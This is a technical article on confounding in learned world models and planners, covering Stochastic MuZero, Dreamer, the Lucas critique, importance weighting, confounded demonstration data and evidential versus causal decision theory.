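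Stochastic MuZero matched ordinary MuZero at Go and did much better at 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears at random after each move. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points at 2048, compared with 625,377 for a program by Guei that used simpler networks and a different search.

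Schrittwieser's blog post on the work, also titled *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), reports that Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong backgammon program. Stochastic MuZero used a much smaller search. Its published settings specify 1,600 simulations per move, while GNUbg examines several million positions on average.

Researchers were still using this design in 2026. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a related planner, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, to measure how rule changes affect the difficulty of a puzzle with randomly drawn blocks. Under the classic rules, the planner averaged 6,544 points out of a possible 6,750. Other work has extended the original MuZero, including *OptionZero* (2025), which plans with learned options, or courses of action lasting several steps.

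### Do the codes act as backdoor variables?

Ozair and colleagues cite the 2020 correction and note that it requires recording the backdoor variable during data collection. They present their own method as an alternative that works with existing records, but don't argue that it removes confounding. The abstract of Antonoglou and colleagues' paper, Schrittwieser's blog post and the published pseudocode describe the codes as a way to model chance, without making a causal argument. We therefore have to infer from how the codes work whether they remove the error.

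The codes can serve as z if they contain everything new that the policy reacted to.

In backgammon, the model's learned chance outcomes appear to correspond to the dice rolls. Schrittwieser's blog post reports that the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. The model receives both players' moves, so the roll is the only new information before each turn. In Go, where nothing is random, the model learned a single outcome.

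The codes could also be sufficient in 2048. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) gives the planner 32 codes. After a slide, at most 15 cells are empty and the new tile is a 2 or a 4, so there are at most 30 possible outcomes. In chess, 16,384 combinations are more than enough to distinguish the opponent's legal replies, if the encoder learns to distinguish them.

Camera images can differ in far more than 32 ways that matter to a policy, so the training determines which differences the codes retain. Ozair and colleagues train their codes to reconstruct the next observation, so some codes, like the cluster index, might record the lighting instead of the bear. Stochastic MuZero has no decoder. It trains its codes to help predict rewards, values and the policy that the next search will produce, as the pseudocode shows.

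Predicting that policy is especially useful. If the code and the history predict the agent's action probabilities exactly, nothing else the agent saw affected its choice. By Bayes' rule, the action carries no further information about the hidden state, which is what a backdoor variable requires.

The remaining prediction error can therefore be a rough test for confounding. In the 90% example, a model without a code can at best predict a 50% chance of a hug, while the real agent's chance is 90% with a teddy and 10% with a grizzly. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is 0.53 bits, which equals the information the action gives about the bear. A code that identifies the bear reduces the divergence to zero. A divergence above zero doesn't prove that the model's reward predictions are wrong, because the action may reveal only something irrelevant, such as the weather.

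An agent that uses learned codes still needs to explore. In the published settings for 2048, the agent always takes the most-visited action after the first 300,000 of 20 million training steps, although the search still adds some noise to the policy prior. The records may then contain few examples of unusual actions after a given code.

### Dreamer-type models

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their policies entirely from simulated experience. A Dreamer-type model keeps a latent state, an internal summary that it updates after each observation. The summary includes a random part, which the model learns to predict so that it can run simulations without observations. The policy chooses actions from the latent state alone, both in the real environment and in simulations.

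By the same test, this design should avoid confounding, because the latent state contains everything the policy can react to and the model generates it at every simulated step. This corresponds to using the full agent state as z. If the latent state didn't record which bear was there, the policy couldn't respond to that difference, so its actions would carry no information about which bear it was.

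The same reasoning applies to *MuDreamer* (2024), which learns to predict future rewards instead of reconstructing images. Leaving details out of the latent state may hurt the policy, but it doesn't confound the model as long as the policy that produced the data acted on that same latent state.

That condition can fail during training because agents often reuse stored observations and actions after the network that computes the latent state has changed. If the old latent state recorded the bear's size and the new one doesn't, the stored actions may carry information that the new model lacks. The effect should be small if the latent state changes little between collection and reuse.

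The random part of the latent state can cause a similar problem. If the agent acted on one random draw but the training program makes a fresh draw from the same observation, the recorded action may contain information that the new draw lacks. Saving the original draw would prevent this.

Some training methods could bring the error back more directly. Rezende and colleagues list a 2018 forerunner of Dreamer among the models with overshoot, and Ozair and colleagues note that it was trained partly on predictions several steps ahead. In such training, the model may receive the recorded actions but generate the intermediate latent states itself. If it generates a grizzly where the agent met and hugged a teddy, it would learn that hugging a grizzly can earn a reward of 1.

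## What other ways are there to correct a policy-dependent model?

Economists encountered policy-dependent models decades before Rezende and colleagues did. By the 1970s, large statistical models of the economy were good at short-term forecasting, and economists also used them to compare government policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that using the models to compare policies was invalid, however accurate their forecasts were. His argument became known as the Lucas critique.

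### The Lucas critique

The models predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, the government's actions and a set of parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists fed in a different series of government actions and kept the parameters fixed. But the parameters partly describe how households and firms make decisions, which depends on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change the parameters.

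One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for output to be higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. In Lucas's simplified account, producers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, producers partly mistake this for extra demand for their own goods, and they produce more. With output and prices in logarithms,

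output − normal output = θβ × (price level − expected price level)

Here β measures how strongly producers respond when the relative price of their own goods seems to have risen, and θ is the share of unexpected price variation that comes from changes in relative prices.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% a year. In a year with 4% inflation, output is about 1% above normal, and a statistical model will reliably capture this pattern. But if the government raises inflation to 4% permanently, the gain disappears once producers expect 4%. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, θ falls, so even surprise inflation has less effect.

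*Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) treats the Lucas critique and the finding of Rezende and colleagues as the same phenomenon. In both cases, a model learned under one policy can fail under another, but for different reasons. The bears in FuzzyBear behave the same way under every policy, and the model fails because it lacks information the agent saw. In Lucas's economy, people respond to the policy itself, so adding a backdoor variable that records why the government took each past action would not be enough to correct the model.

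Lucas proposed estimating how the parameters depend on the government's policy rule. Economists could then compare rules that the public knows and understands, but not arbitrary series of government actions.

### Blind policies

In machine learning, the problem came up in work on predictive state representations. These models describe an environment's state by the probabilities of various tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and it succeeds if the agent takes those actions and then sees those observations. The usual way to estimate a test's probability from data is

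(times the test succeeded) / (times the agent took the test's actions)

*Learning Predictive State Representations Using Non-Blind Policies* (Bowling, McCracken et al., 2006) showed that this estimate is unbiased only if the data come from a "blind" policy, which ignores observations when choosing actions.

An example of a two-step test in FuzzyBear is "visit the forest and see a teddy, then hug it and earn 1". Its true probability is 0.5, the share of teddies. In the earlier example, an agent that was right about 90% of the bears made 1,000 visits, and 450 of its 500 hugs went to teddies. The usual estimate is therefore 0.9.

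The correction divides each success by the probability with which the policy chose the test's actions:

estimated probability = (1/N) Σ 1 / [π(a₀) π(a₁ | y₁)]

The sum runs over the successes, N is the number of attempts, and y₁ is the observation before the second action. The agent always visited the forest and hugged teddies with probability 0.9, so each success counts as 1/0.9. The 450 weighted successes add up to 500, and dividing by the 1,000 attempts gives 0.5.

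For the matching test with a grizzly, the other 50 hugs each count as 1/0.1, so they also add up to 500. Together, the two tests give the correct value of 0.25 for hugging every bear.

Estimating each step separately gives the same probability without knowledge of the policy. The agent met a teddy on 500 of 1,000 visits, and all 450 of its teddy hugs earned a reward of 1, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But this method requires a record of which bear the agent met, while the weighted version requires only the probability of each action taken.

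Hefny, Downey and Gordon (2017), in *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems*, still assume that a blind policy collected the data, so that they can treat seeing an action as equivalent to setting it. They mention weighting as an alternative, but warn that it requires knowing the data-collection policy and can make the estimates very noisy.

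Talvitie and Singh (2011) studied partial models in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* and were aware of the problem. In a footnote, they cite Bowling and colleagues and assume a blind policy "for simplicity's sake". One of their examples is Three Card Monte, a street game in which a dealer shuffles three cards and the player has to find the ace. A complete model of the game would have to predict the dealer's next swap. Their model takes each swap as an input and predicts only whether each card is the ace, so it needs just three states, however complicated the dealer's behaviour is.

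Confounding would probably not have affected Talvitie and Singh's experiments even with a policy that reacted to the game, because their models predict only the result of the next action and receive the relevant history up to that point. But the models don't predict the dealer's swaps in Three Card Monte, so they can't simulate the game for a planner. Talvitie and Singh instead gave the predictions to an agent that learned by trial and error, and in this game it eventually did as well as an agent given the true probabilities.

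The training data came from an agent that chose at random among four actions, only one of which was to watch the dealer. Collecting data this way can be very wasteful, because the agent would watch throughout a ten-action sequence only about once in a million attempts.

### Weighting the data towards a new policy

Dividing by π is a special case of importance weighting, which makes data from one policy resemble data from another. To fit a model to a planning policy ψ, the training program multiplies each sample by

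w = Πⱼ ψ(aⱼ | sⱼ) / π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

where the product runs over the actions up to that point. Actions that ψ would choose more often than π count for more, and actions that ψ would never choose count for nothing. If ψ hugs every bear, ψ(hug | s) is 1 and the weights for the hugs are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, as before.

The weights multiply from step to step, so they can quickly become extreme. Suppose the agent meets a new bear at every step, and the plan is to hug all of them. The table shows the effect on a million sequences recorded from the agent that was right 90% of the time. The last column gives roughly how many equally weighted sequences would be as informative.

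| Hugs in the plan | Largest possible weight | Sequences with any weight | Equivalent number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500,000 | 180,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 5,800 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 31,000 | 190 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 980 | Less than 1 |

With ten hugs, the result depends almost entirely on whether the data happen to include a few very rare sequences.

One way to limit this is to weight only the most recent actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) proves that the error of such a method shrinks as the data grow, at a rate that depends on how much the two policies overlap and how quickly the effects of the past fade. It also proves that no method can achieve a better rate without further assumptions.

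When every bear is new, weighting only the latest hug is enough to predict its reward, so the equivalent number stays at 180,000 however long the plan is. But if the same bear stays for two hugs, the unweighted first hug still counts as evidence of a teddy, so the model predicts a reward of 0.85 for the second hug instead of 0.25.

### Weighted partial models

Chaudhari and colleagues apply importance weights to a model that predicts the next observation and reward from the current observation and action. In their example, the agent first goes up or down, reaching one of two places that look the same. Going up next earns 10 if the first move was up and loses 10 if it was down. If the data come from an agent that went up twice, the model learns a reward of +10 for going up from that observation. If they come from an agent that went down and then up, it learns −10 for the same input.

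The cause here differs slightly from that in FuzzyBear, where the model goes wrong because the agent saw something extra. In this example, the model goes wrong because its inputs leave out the agent's first action. A model with overshoot receives all the actions, so it would distinguish the two cases.

Weighting can correct the reward only if the data include both routes. Suppose the old agent went up first 90% of the time and always went up second. Without weights, the model learns an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. When we evaluate "down, then up", the sequences that began with going up get zero weight, so the estimate becomes −10.

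Chaudhari and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, their weighted model converges to the model that ψ's own data would have produced. The total reward it predicts for ψ also converges to the true value. Both results hold if π had some chance of taking every action that ψ might take.

These guarantees apply to evaluating ψ, but not to searching the same model for a better policy. For example, suppose ψ hugs every teddy and runs from every grizzly. After weighting, only hugs given to teddies count, so a model with overshoot predicts a reward of 1 for hugging. It correctly values ψ at 0.5, because ψ hugs only half the time. But a planner searching that model would choose to hug every bear and expect a reward of 1. In this case, weighting the data towards a better policy makes the model more misleading for planning.

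Choosing a blind ψ avoids this. If the weights make the old agent's data resemble those of an agent that flips a coin to decide whether to hug or run, the teddy hugs and grizzly hugs count equally, and the model predicts a reward of 0.25 for hugging. A single model that takes the actions as inputs and has been weighted towards a blind policy can evaluate every fixed plan, so these plans don't require the refitting for each new ψ that Rezende and colleagues object to.

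Chaudhari and colleagues estimated the rewards of given policies in four environments: a small graph, a pole-balancing task with part of the state hidden, and simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Breakout. In most of them, the unweighted model had an error that more data did not remove. The weighted model became more accurate with more data.

The experiments also tested "clipping" the weights, which appears to mean multiplying the policy ratios for only the last few steps. In a separate test, the next observation depended on a known number of past steps. Clipping caused errors when it kept fewer steps than that number, but almost none when it kept more. Clipping often improved the reward estimates by making them less noisy, even in Asterix, where episodes last about 100 steps. The experiments did not test whether a planner using the weighted model would make better decisions.

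### Choosing a remedy

The table compares importance weighting with the backdoor correction and three simpler remedies.

| Remedy | What the data must include | What one trained model can evaluate | Variance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor variable | z and the actions | Policies that react only through z | Low | Predicting z, and some exploration |
| Modelling every observation | All observations and actions | Any policy | High, from irrelevant details | Generating every observation |
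| Blind data collection | Actions and outcomes | Fixed plans | Low in simulation | Large amounts of poorly targeted data |
| Importance weighting | Probabilities of the actions taken, and whatever ψ reacts to | One reactive policy, or all fixed plans | Grows quickly with the length of the plan | Refitting for each reactive policy |
| Retraining | Actions and outcomes under the latest policy | The latest policy, and changes to its first action | Low in simulation | New data after every change |

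This comparison is mostly theoretical. Rezende and colleagues did not test importance weighting against their own method, and Chaudhari and colleagues compared theirs with an unweighted model and with model-free methods.

Both the backdoor correction and importance weighting need exploration. The backdoor correction suits designers who control the agent and want a planner to try many policies. Importance weighting suits tasks such as checking a few proposed policies over short sequences before using any of them. If the data include the images, it can also evaluate a policy that reacts to something z leaves out, such as whether a bear is a panda or a grizzly.

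Old data may be usable even if nobody saved z or the action probabilities. If designers kept the observations and the old policy network, they can run the network on them again to recover the probabilities. They can then calculate importance weights or use the probabilities as z.

Modelling every observation makes sense when observations are small, or when designers don't yet know which policies they will want to evaluate. Theoretical results also support building a full model. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) studies policies that depend on their whole history in partly hidden environments. It proves that evaluating these policies without a model is very hard in several settings, and that a simple model-based method avoids some of this difficulty.

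Blind data collection is most practical in a fast simulator with short tasks, where wasted attempts take little time. A robot's attempts are slower and can cause damage. Zhu notes that large datasets with recorded actions are expensive to collect, particularly in the physical world. That is also a reason against retraining after every change of policy.

Retraining makes the model accurate for the latest policy but doesn't remove the confounding. Economic forecasters similarly refitted their equations often and adjusted them after recent errors. Lucas argued that this could explain why their short-term forecasts were good even though their long-term policy comparisons were meaningless.

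Retraining can still be enough for a planner that changes only the agent's next action, since even the non-causal model estimates that action's value correctly. The agent could improve one action at a time, with retraining after each change, but the planner could not rely on the model for plans that change later actions too.

None of these remedies work on existing data if the old policy depended on unrecorded information and its action probabilities are unknown. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor, 2019) points out that the probabilities needed for importance weighting can't be estimated from such data, because they depend on the missing information.

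## What if the data record someone else's choices?

Many world models from 2025 and 2026 learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people or expert programs at work. For example, *Vid2World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 95 hours of human play in the shooting game Counter-Strike, scraped from online servers. The recordings contain the video frames and the players' actions, but not the players' reasons for them.

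Players know things that the frames don't show. They may hear footsteps behind a wall or remember where an enemy went a minute ago. The training clips are only 16 frames long, about one second at the recordings' frame rate of 16 per second. If players often turn towards a doorway because they hear someone coming, a model trained on the frames can learn that turning makes an enemy appear, just as the model in FuzzyBear learned that hugging makes a bear friendly.

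A model can generate convincing video and still be wrong about the effects of actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes models that generate plausible futures from models that correctly predict how actions change those futures. It notes that a plausible prediction is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of actions.

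### Why the 2020 correction doesn't carry over

Rezende and colleagues propose a correction that depends on a variable recorded inside the agent's program, at a step between what the agent knows and what it does. A human player has no such program to record from, and the game's log contains only the executed actions.

Designers can't solve the problem by training a network afterwards to guess each action from the frames and using its probabilities as z. Recomputed probabilities work for an old policy network because it acted on the same inputs, but the player also acted on the footsteps. Two moments with identical frames get the same z whether or not the player heard anything, so the turn still carries information about the enemy.

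Even a log of intentions might not be enough. People usually do what they intend, so the data would contain few cases where the intended and executed actions differ by chance, and thus little evidence about what happens when a planner overrides the intention.

### Two worlds with the same data

Yu gives a small example of the problem. A demonstrator sees a fair coin flip and chooses action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. The learner sees the action and the outcome, but not the coin. In one world the outcome copies the action, and in the other it copies the coin.

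| World | What decides the outcome | Success after action 1 in the data | Success when someone sets action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The action | 100% | 100% |
| Second | The coin | 100% | 50% |

The demonstrator's action always matches the coin, so the two worlds produce identical records, and a perfectly trained model predicts certain success for action 1 in both. Suppose success is worth 1 and the planner could instead take a sure reward of 0.75. It should refuse the sure reward in the first world and accept it in the second, but it can't tell from the records which world it is in.

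Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind would not help, and neither would a careless demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator copies the coin only 90% of the time, and whether an action succeeds still depends only on the coin. Action 1 then succeeds in 90% of recorded cases. The records would look the same if each action worked as intended 90% of the time, whatever the coin showed.

Yu's paper is mainly about "world-action models", which predict a future and then infer an action that fits it. Such a model, if trained perfectly on demonstrations, chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did, given the model's observations. It therefore imitates the demonstrator without comparing the effects of different actions.

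Imitation avoids the planner's exaggerated predictions but loses the demonstrator's private information. In FuzzyBear, a demonstrator who responds correctly to 90% of the bears will hug on half of all visits and earn an average reward of 0.425 per visit. An imitator that can't see the bears would also hug on half its visits, but at random, and would earn an average of 0.125.

### What one trial is worth

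Yu also proves a theorem about the value of experiments, using a different pair of worlds. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2, and never tries action 1, which would give 1 in one world and 0 in the other.

A learner that sees only the demonstrations must behave the same way in both worlds. If it takes action 1 with probability p, it loses on average (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, compared with the best action. The larger of these losses is at least 1/4, and equals 1/4 only when p = 1/2. A perfect imitator never takes action 1, so it loses 1/2 on average in the first world. But a learner that can try action 1 once finds out which world it is in and loses nothing afterwards.

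The problem here is missing support, meaning that the data contain no examples of action 1. If the demonstrator occasionally tried it, the data would show its effect, since no hidden variable affects the outcome. In the coin example, each action already makes up half the data, so better coverage of the actions would not help.

Hidden causes can also make experiments less decisive. In the coin example, one failure after setting action 1 proves that the coin decides the outcome. A success proves little, because it would happen half the time even if the coin decided the outcome. In that case, the chance of seeing only successes doesn't drop below 1% until the seventh trial.

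### When prediction and intervention agree

Demonstrations don't always cause confounding. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, give four conditions under which a model of robot data predicts the effects of setting an action:

- The outcome recorded after an action is the one that setting the action would have produced in that situation.
- Every action the planner considers had some chance of occurring, given the recorded history.
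- Setting the action changes how the action is chosen and leaves the rest of the process alone.
- Once the recorded history is known, the demonstrator's choice carries no further information about what each action would lead to.

The last condition doesn't require the history to reveal everything about the environment. Suppose a robot has to move boxes that look identical, half light and half heavy. A shove moves only the light ones. If the demonstrator uses only the camera images to decide whether to shove, half the recorded shoves will be of light boxes. The model predicts that a shove works 50% of the time, which is correct for a box of unknown weight.

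Now suppose the demonstrator is a person who first lifts a corner of each box and shoves only the light ones. Every recorded shove succeeds, so the model predicts a 100% success rate, but a robot that shoved every box would still succeed only half the time. The model doesn't observe the weight in either case, but the weight influenced the choice only in the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that partial observability does not by itself cause confounding.

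The model must also receive the relevant history. If a driver brakes because of a sign they passed ten seconds ago, a model with a one-second memory lacks the reason for braking, even though the camera recorded the sign.

Even when all four conditions hold, the data give only the distribution of outcomes for each action separately. Suppose two routes each get a delivery through on half of all days. They might succeed on the same days or on opposite days, and you couldn't tell which from records of one route per day. If they succeed on opposite days, switching routes would reverse every outcome. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this point. The distinction matters for a planner that has to limit how often a change of plan makes things worse, but not for one that maximizes average reward.

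Their paper also outlines a test that deliberately breaks the fourth condition by giving the demonstrator private information. The paper describes the design of the experiments but reports no results.

### When experts always act alike

Most of the recent experimental evidence concerns missing support. Nam and colleagues show why it can lead a model to ignore the action it receives, as they suspect happened in Push-T. Averaged over the expert's choices, the next state s′ after state s has the distribution

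p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the sum has only one term. The model can then fit the data perfectly by predicting what usually happens next, without using the action.

When Nam and colleagues swapped in different actions, the models' predictions changed little in situations such as approaching the block in Push-T, heading for the passage between two rooms, and carrying a peg to its target. They caution that a small change isn't necessarily wrong, since some actions do make little difference.

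When the models received the true state, planning stayed as good or improved on new goals that required only free movement. It got worse on goals that required pushing, grasping or inserting an object, where the effect of a movement depends heavily on the object's exact position.

A dataset can have better coverage without including every possible combination of variables. Nam and colleagues point out that each part of the next state may depend on only a few variables. If a distant cube's position doesn't affect how a gripper moves through empty space, the model needs examples of the gripper's positions and movements, but they don't have to be repeated for every position of the cube.

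Their action test would not detect the error in FuzzyBear, because that model does respond to the action. Replacing "hug" with "run" changes its prediction from 0.85 to 0.

### CURE and the assumption behind it

CURE, the method in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, checks whether a model's data support a planner's decision. For each alternative that the data cover, it takes how much better the model predicts the planner's choice will be and subtracts a penalty. The penalty grows with the model's estimated error and with the difference between how well the data cover the two choices. CURE treats the decision as supported if the result is above a set tolerance for every such alternative.

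In the simulated tabletop task, only 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest, on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random one. Video quality was a poor guide to regret. When Kim and colleagues instead selected the 22% of decisions with the most accurate pixels, those decisions had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

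When a decision fails the check, CURE can give more weight to rare actions in training, run more simulations, or collect new recordings. The table shows average regret over four tasks. The demonstrator departed from its usual action in 0.5% of the recordings with low coverage, 5% with partial coverage and 25% with high coverage.

| Method | Low coverage | Partial coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
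| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More simulations only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New recordings only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

New recordings helped most when coverage was low, since neither reweighting nor extra simulation can supply examples that the data lack.

These results don't cover hidden confounding, because CURE assumes there is none. The experiments vary how often the demonstrator tries unusual actions, but they don't include cases where the demonstrator has information that the model lacks.

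The reweighting comes from ADIGen, a method that Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* to correct for confounding by recorded variables. ADIGen learns the importance weights directly, because dividing by an estimate of π can be unstable. It then combines the weights with a model of the outcomes so that the bias depends on the product of their errors. A good estimate of either one therefore partly makes up for a poor estimate of the other.

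Reweighting the data doesn't help if the records leave out the confounder. In the 90% bear example, suppose the records show only that the demonstrator entered the forest and then hugged or ran. Each action already occurs half the time, so weighting the data towards an even mix of the two leaves the prediction for hugging at 0.85.

CURE's new recordings could in principle reduce confounding, because CURE selects the action that the robot carries out. But CURE collects them only where actions are rare, so it wouldn't collect them for hugs, which are common in the forest data.

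### Does guiding a video towards an action count as intervening?

Vid2World turns a video generator into a world model by adding actions to its inputs. During training, the program hides each action with 20% probability, so the model learns to predict the next frame both with and without the action. During generation, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so the video follows the action more closely. Huang and colleagues call this "causal action guidance" and write that it is "effectively performing an intervention".

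Their own derivation doesn't support that description. It uses Bayes' rule to show that guidance draws the next frame x from

p̃(x | a, h) ∝ p(x | h) p(a | x, h)^ω

where h is the history and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1, this is the ordinary observational conditional p(x | a, h). The term p(a | x, h) describes how often the demonstrator took the action when that frame followed, so it contains the demonstrator's private reasons for acting.

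Stronger guidance can therefore make confounding worse. In the bear example, let x be the first frame that shows the bear. The two bears are equally likely when the model doesn't condition on the action, and setting the action would keep the odds at 1 to 1. Conditioning on hugging with ω = 1 raises the probability of a teddy to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The paper uses a guidance scale of 2.5, which corresponds to ω = 3.5 if the formula's constant of proportionality is 1. The odds of a teddy then rise to 9^3.5, or 2,187 to 1, and the predicted reward for hugging reaches 0.999.

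Guidance can still help when the demonstrator had no private information or when the model responds too weakly to actions, but it cannot separate an action's effects from its causes.

*CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison and describes it more cautiously. During training, the model makes one prediction with the action and one without it. The parts of the video where the two differ most get more weight, so training focuses less on static backgrounds and more on moving arms and handled objects. When both started from the same video generator, this weighting gave better results than uniform weighting across several kinds of task.

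Fang and colleagues state that the difference between the two predictions is not interventional in the sense of do-calculus, the formal rules for reasoning about the effects of setting variables. One reason is that both predictions start from a noisy version of the real future, which the action has already affected. They use "causal" in a looser sense because the method only needs to rank parts of the video by how much their prediction depends on the action. With confounded data, that ranking could include the bear's face, since information about the hug helps the model predict which bear is there.

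### Agents that use several tools

The same problem can arise without video. Song and Cai study language-model agents that operate connected services, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. Suppose staff mark an order as paid only after checking that the item is in stock. In the logs, orders marked as paid will ship promptly. But if an agent marks an order as paid without checking the stock, the order may not ship.

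Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, looks for links between services by recording what an agent did in one service and what changed in another. It treats the executed actions as "intervention-like evidence" and checks whether the same response follows repeatedly, in the right direction and after a similar delay. It then combines the links with separate models of each service. Song and Cai report the clearest improvements in tasks with structured tools.

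Whether the actions are good evidence depends on how the agent chose them. If the agent marks orders as paid only after receiving a message that the item is in stock, and the method leaves out that message, repeating the action will not reveal the confounder, because the response will follow just as reliably every time.

Song and Cai prove that enough trials will find all the true links with high probability. With ten links, each detectable in 40% of trials, 18 trials per link are enough for a 99% chance of finding them all. But the theorem doesn't limit false links, and the rule they analyse accepts a link after a single successful trial. If an unrelated pair of services passed the check by coincidence in 5% of trials, the rule would have about a 60% chance of accepting that false link within 18 trials.

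### Recording more and perturbing actions

The most direct remedy is to record what the demonstrator knew. In Yu's example, adding the coin to the learner's history gives the learner the information behind each choice. If the demonstrator sometimes acts against the coin, the learner can then separate the action's effect from the coin's. For Counter-Strike, this would mean recording the sound and giving the model a much longer memory.

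Designers could also limit what the demonstrator knows. A person operating a robot from another room, using only its camera images, can't feel the weight of a box. The person may still use past experience, but that confounds the data only if it includes information about this particular box that the images lack.

When nobody can list what the demonstrator noticed, an alternative is to perturb the actions at random. Suppose a robot usually follows its operator's commands (the intended actions) but occasionally explores by taking a random action instead, and the log records both the command and the executed action. Given the command, the executed action depends only on chance, so the command can serve as z even if the operator felt the weight of the box.

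A robot that later works alone can use this correction only in part, because it can't carry out plans that depend on the operator's commands, which it no longer receives. The model can still average over the commands that an operator might have given, which gives the correct value of 0.25 for hugging every bear. If it also generates the robot's observations, it can evaluate plans that react to them.

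Random actions may also be dangerous or annoying. Small random changes to a car's steering are safer than random turns, but they reveal only the effects of small changes.

### Combining demonstrations with a few experiments

Demonstrations are usually plentiful and experiments expensive, so it makes sense to use both. Even confounded demonstrations limit what the effect of an action can be. If p(a) is the share of cases in which the demonstrator took the action, then

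p(a) p(y | a) ≤ p(y | do(a)) ≤ p(a) p(y | a) + 1 − p(a)

The lower limit is reached if the action would never have led to y in the other cases, and the upper limit is reached if it always would have. In Yu's example, the limits for success after action 1 are 50% and 100%, which are the true values in the two worlds.

For the bears, the recorded hugs earned an average reward of 0.85 and made up half the visits. A hug on one of the other visits would have earned between −0.5 and 1, so the average reward for hugging every bear must be between 0.175 and 0.925. These limits would rule out hugging every bear if staying at home gave a reward of 0.95, but with a reward of 0.6 they don't show which choice is better.

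A few experiments can then settle the question. Rewards from hugging whichever bear appears average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.75. After 20 such hugs, the average would typically be about two standard errors below 0.6.

Simply adding the experiments to the demonstrations wastes most of this information. It would take about 360 experimental hugs to outweigh 500 recorded ones, and about 360,000 to outweigh 500,000. If the training program keeps track of which hugs were experiments, 20 are still enough in either case.

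*Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023) applies that distinction by training one model on both demonstrations and experiments. The model includes a hidden variable that stands for what the demonstrator knew. This variable can influence both the action and the outcome in the demonstrations, but only the outcome in the experiments. The model must fit both datasets with a single description of the environment, and the planner then uses its predictions for actions that someone sets.

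Gasse and colleagues prove that, given enough demonstrations, the method can learn from fewer experiments, however the demonstrator behaved. In their tests, demonstrations sped up learning with the corrected method but slowed it when treated as if they were experiments.

Lingxiao Wang, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang (2020) present an algorithm in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* that first adjusts the demonstrations for confounding and then explores where the adjusted data leave the most uncertainty. They prove that this can reduce the reward lost during learning, by an amount that depends on how informative the adjusted demonstrations are. The adjustment requires either a record of some of the confounders or a suitable variable between the action and its outcome.

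Gasse and colleagues tested their method only on small synthetic problems. A hidden variable needs just two values to represent a coin or a bear, but one that represents everything a driver or a Counter-Strike player noticed would be much harder to learn.

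## What does the case show about an agent that treats its own choices as evidence?

The planner in AvoidFuzzyBear goes wrong because it treats a hug it only imagined as evidence that the bear is a teddy. Philosophers have long disputed whether a rational agent should ever treat its own choices as evidence. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they indicate, so the best act is the one the agent would be happiest to learn it was going to perform. Causal decision theory instead ranks acts by what they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision aims "for the good and not just signs of the good".

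### The smoking lesion

The standard example is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them inclined to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, and a person who enjoys smoking has to decide whether to do it. Smoking would be evidence that the person has the lesion, so evidential decision theory, applied in the simplest way, advises against it. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

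Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a different story with the same structure, since everybody knows that real smoking causes cancer. Half of all people carry a parasite that makes them ill and also attracts them to cats. When offered a kitten, 80% of infected people pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and having the parasite costs 10. Writing s for whether the person is infected and u for the value of the result, the two theories calculate

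evidential value of a = Σₛ P(s | a) u(s, a)

causal value of a = Σₛ P(s) u(s, a)

By Bayes' rule, 80% of the people who pet the kitten are infected, and 20% of those who don't.

| | Pet | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | −7 | −2 |
| Causal value | −4 | −5 |

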